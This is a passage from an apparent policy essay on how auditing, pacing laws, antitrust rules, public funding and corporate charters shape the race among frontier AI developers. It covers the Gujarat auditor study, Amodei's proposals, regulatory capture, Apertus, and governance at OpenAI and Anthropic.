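One possible solution is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met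 the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The auditors' skills and the pollution limits were the same in both groups, so the improvement came from changing the auditors' incentives.

In principle, the accord would be easy to adapt in this way. The six companies could pay into a fund, and an independent body could assign the auditors. One difficulty is that few people can audit a frontier model, and many of them have worked in the industry or hope to. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports distrust of evaluators because of their close ties to developers and their shared investors and funders.

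An administration that wants American companies to win the AI race could pressure government evaluators, just as a paying customer could pressure private ones. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, which is supposed to be independent, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

### Proposals to slow everyone down

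In September 2026 the leaders of the main American laboratories publicly asked for something closer to a common rule. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed this within nine hours. We would expect such support if the companies face a collective action problem, although it is also easy to express.

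Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that democratic governments and companies jointly limit the pace of development, and that the United States seek agreements with China. Anthropic promised to do the first on its own. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Admitting evaluators is easier to promise than slowing down, because their presence need not delay a release.

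In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law to cover every frontier developer. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

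The waiting period would change the race most directly. A company could no longer gain a head start by using a new model immediately, and a careful company would lose nothing by testing during the wait. The effect of the waiting period would depend on how often it applied. If four generations of models each triggered a wait, development would take 8 to 12 months longer. In Gan's scenario, a common rule that adds at most 12 months still leaves almost two-thirds of the danger.

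An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Berkowitz quotes Amodei's warning that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states. Amodei thinks the easiest international agreement would be a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing to limit how fast AI can improve itself would be harder still. Rugaber and colleagues report that in September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but that Trump told reporters he saw little reason to cooperate further while America was ahead.

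### The charge of regulatory capture

In September, David Sacks, who formerly led the Trump administration's AI policy, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they did not, their calls were "just another bid for regulatory capture". He made the same charge against the November plan. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry or its largest firms obtain rules that serve their own interests. Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, argued that established firms often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors.

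Rules with a high fixed cost do burden small companies more than large ones. If audits and paperwork cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on them, while one with $100 million spends half. A revenue threshold like California's largely removes this problem.

A speed limit raises another version of the problem. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but objects to letting Anthropic, which Karpf considers the current leader, decide how to slow it. The limit's effect on competition would depend heavily on how the law defined "much stronger". If it meant stronger than any existing model, the leader would have to wait while others caught up. If it meant stronger than the company's own previous model, everyone would wait and the leader would keep its lead.

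Sacks's dare is less convincing. In the two-firm game, a company that prefers a common rule still loses if it slows down before its rival, so its refusal to do so does not prove bad faith. A selfish motive for supporting a rule also does not make the rule harmful. For example, a strict braking standard would benefit pedestrians as well as the carmakers with the best brakes.

The proposals have not yet persuaded lawmakers. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" for them outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects legislation to become more likely once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, though the White House may still oppose it.

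### Why competitors cannot simply agree

Companies that want to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law. Section 1 of America's Sherman Act prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to delay better products looks like one. Customers who win such a case receive three times their losses.

An agreement between competitors may violate antitrust law even if its motive is good. In the 1970s a society of American engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous and said that such arguments should be made to Congress. AI developers who agreed to slow down because competition was making their products unsafe would be making a very similar argument.

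Courts have reason to be suspicious of safety agreements between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing to hold back equipment that would have reduced air pollution. The companies settled without admitting it. Companies that meet to discuss safety can agree to do less as well as more, and the people who would be harmed take no part in the discussion.

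On 18 September 2026, six days after the laboratory heads endorsed a slowdown, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the heads' public support for it amounted to an illegal agreement. The plaintiffs will need evidence of an actual agreement, since companies may lawfully reach the same decision separately. Subscribers lose if better models arrive later, while much of the benefit of caution would go to people who don't pay for a chatbot.

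Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety discussions, whereas Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. In that guidance, regulators could distinguish sharing a test for dangerous abilities, which leaves each company free to compete, from agreeing on release dates.

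A law would largely avoid the problem. Companies that obey the same legal waiting period have not made an agreement with one another, and antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby for legislation together. This gives the companies a good legal reason to ask for regulation, whatever other motives they have. For the same reason, the accord's regular meetings on standards carry more legal risk than a statute setting the same standards would.

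### Publicly funded models

Liability and regulation change what a profit-seeking company gains or loses. Another approach is to fund developers that do not need profits. One of the most ambitious examples is Apertus, a language model that the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich released with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters. The developers trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages and published its weights, its training code and the means to reconstruct its training data.

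The universities answer mainly to the Swiss federal government, which funds them, and through it to Swiss voters. They have no advertisers to please. Outsiders can also examine Apertus more fully than any leading commercial developer allows with its own models. A researcher who suspected that Apertus treated some group of applicants unfairly could investigate without a company's permission.

But public funding changes the developer's incentives, not those of whoever uses the model. An insurer could still build a claims tool on Apertus that rejects as many claims as the insurer wants.

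Apertus has also had little effect on the race. On release it performed about as well as open models that Meta had published a year earlier, so the leading companies had no reason to speed up or slow down. A public model powerful enough to take their customers could reduce the value of winning, but it would cost far more, and it might become another competitor in the race.

### Charters, trustees and shareholders

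A company can also change whose interests its directors must consider. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must act for its shareholders, while those of a *public benefit corporation* must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose stated in the charter and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both Delaware public benefit corporations.

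That description includes affected third parties, such as rejected job applicants, but gives them no way to enforce their interests. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and in a listed company they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million is about 24,100 shares.

Companies can also give up the status easily. xAI registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada, where the rules are similar, but had dropped the status by May 2024, according to CNBC. The main value of the status may be that it gives directors a stronger defense if shareholders sue them for delaying a profitable model for safety reasons.

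Legal control of a company does not guarantee control in practice either, because a board cannot do without the staff. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board, whose duty was to the organisation's mission and not to investors, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many of whom stood to profit from their shares, threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the board left.

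When OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a stricter condition than the law requires. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The non-profit foundation appoints the directors, and the attorney general can monitor whether the company keeps its promises. This gives an elected official some power to act for people outside the company, though they cannot compel her to use it.

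Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the board and may not directly hold company stock. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the trust would keep this power indefinitely after the company's listing, although the company can amend the arrangement. On almost all other votes, a single share held through a company owned by the seven founders carries 50.1% of the vote, so public shareholders have very little say.

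This arrangement protects Anthropic from investors who might demand faster releases at the expense of safety. Anthropic still faces pressure from customers and rivals, because it needs revenue to train its models, and a falling share price would make it harder to raise money and keep staff. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment while it was privately held and the trust could already elect a majority of the board, which suggests that distance from ordinary shareholders was not enough to preserve the commitment.

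The trustees and founders may care deeply about the people Claude affects, but those people did not choose them and cannot remove them. A company can give board seats to people other than its owners. Under German law, employees elect half of the supervisory board in the largest companies. But a workforce is much easier to organise into an electorate than scattered patients and job applicants.
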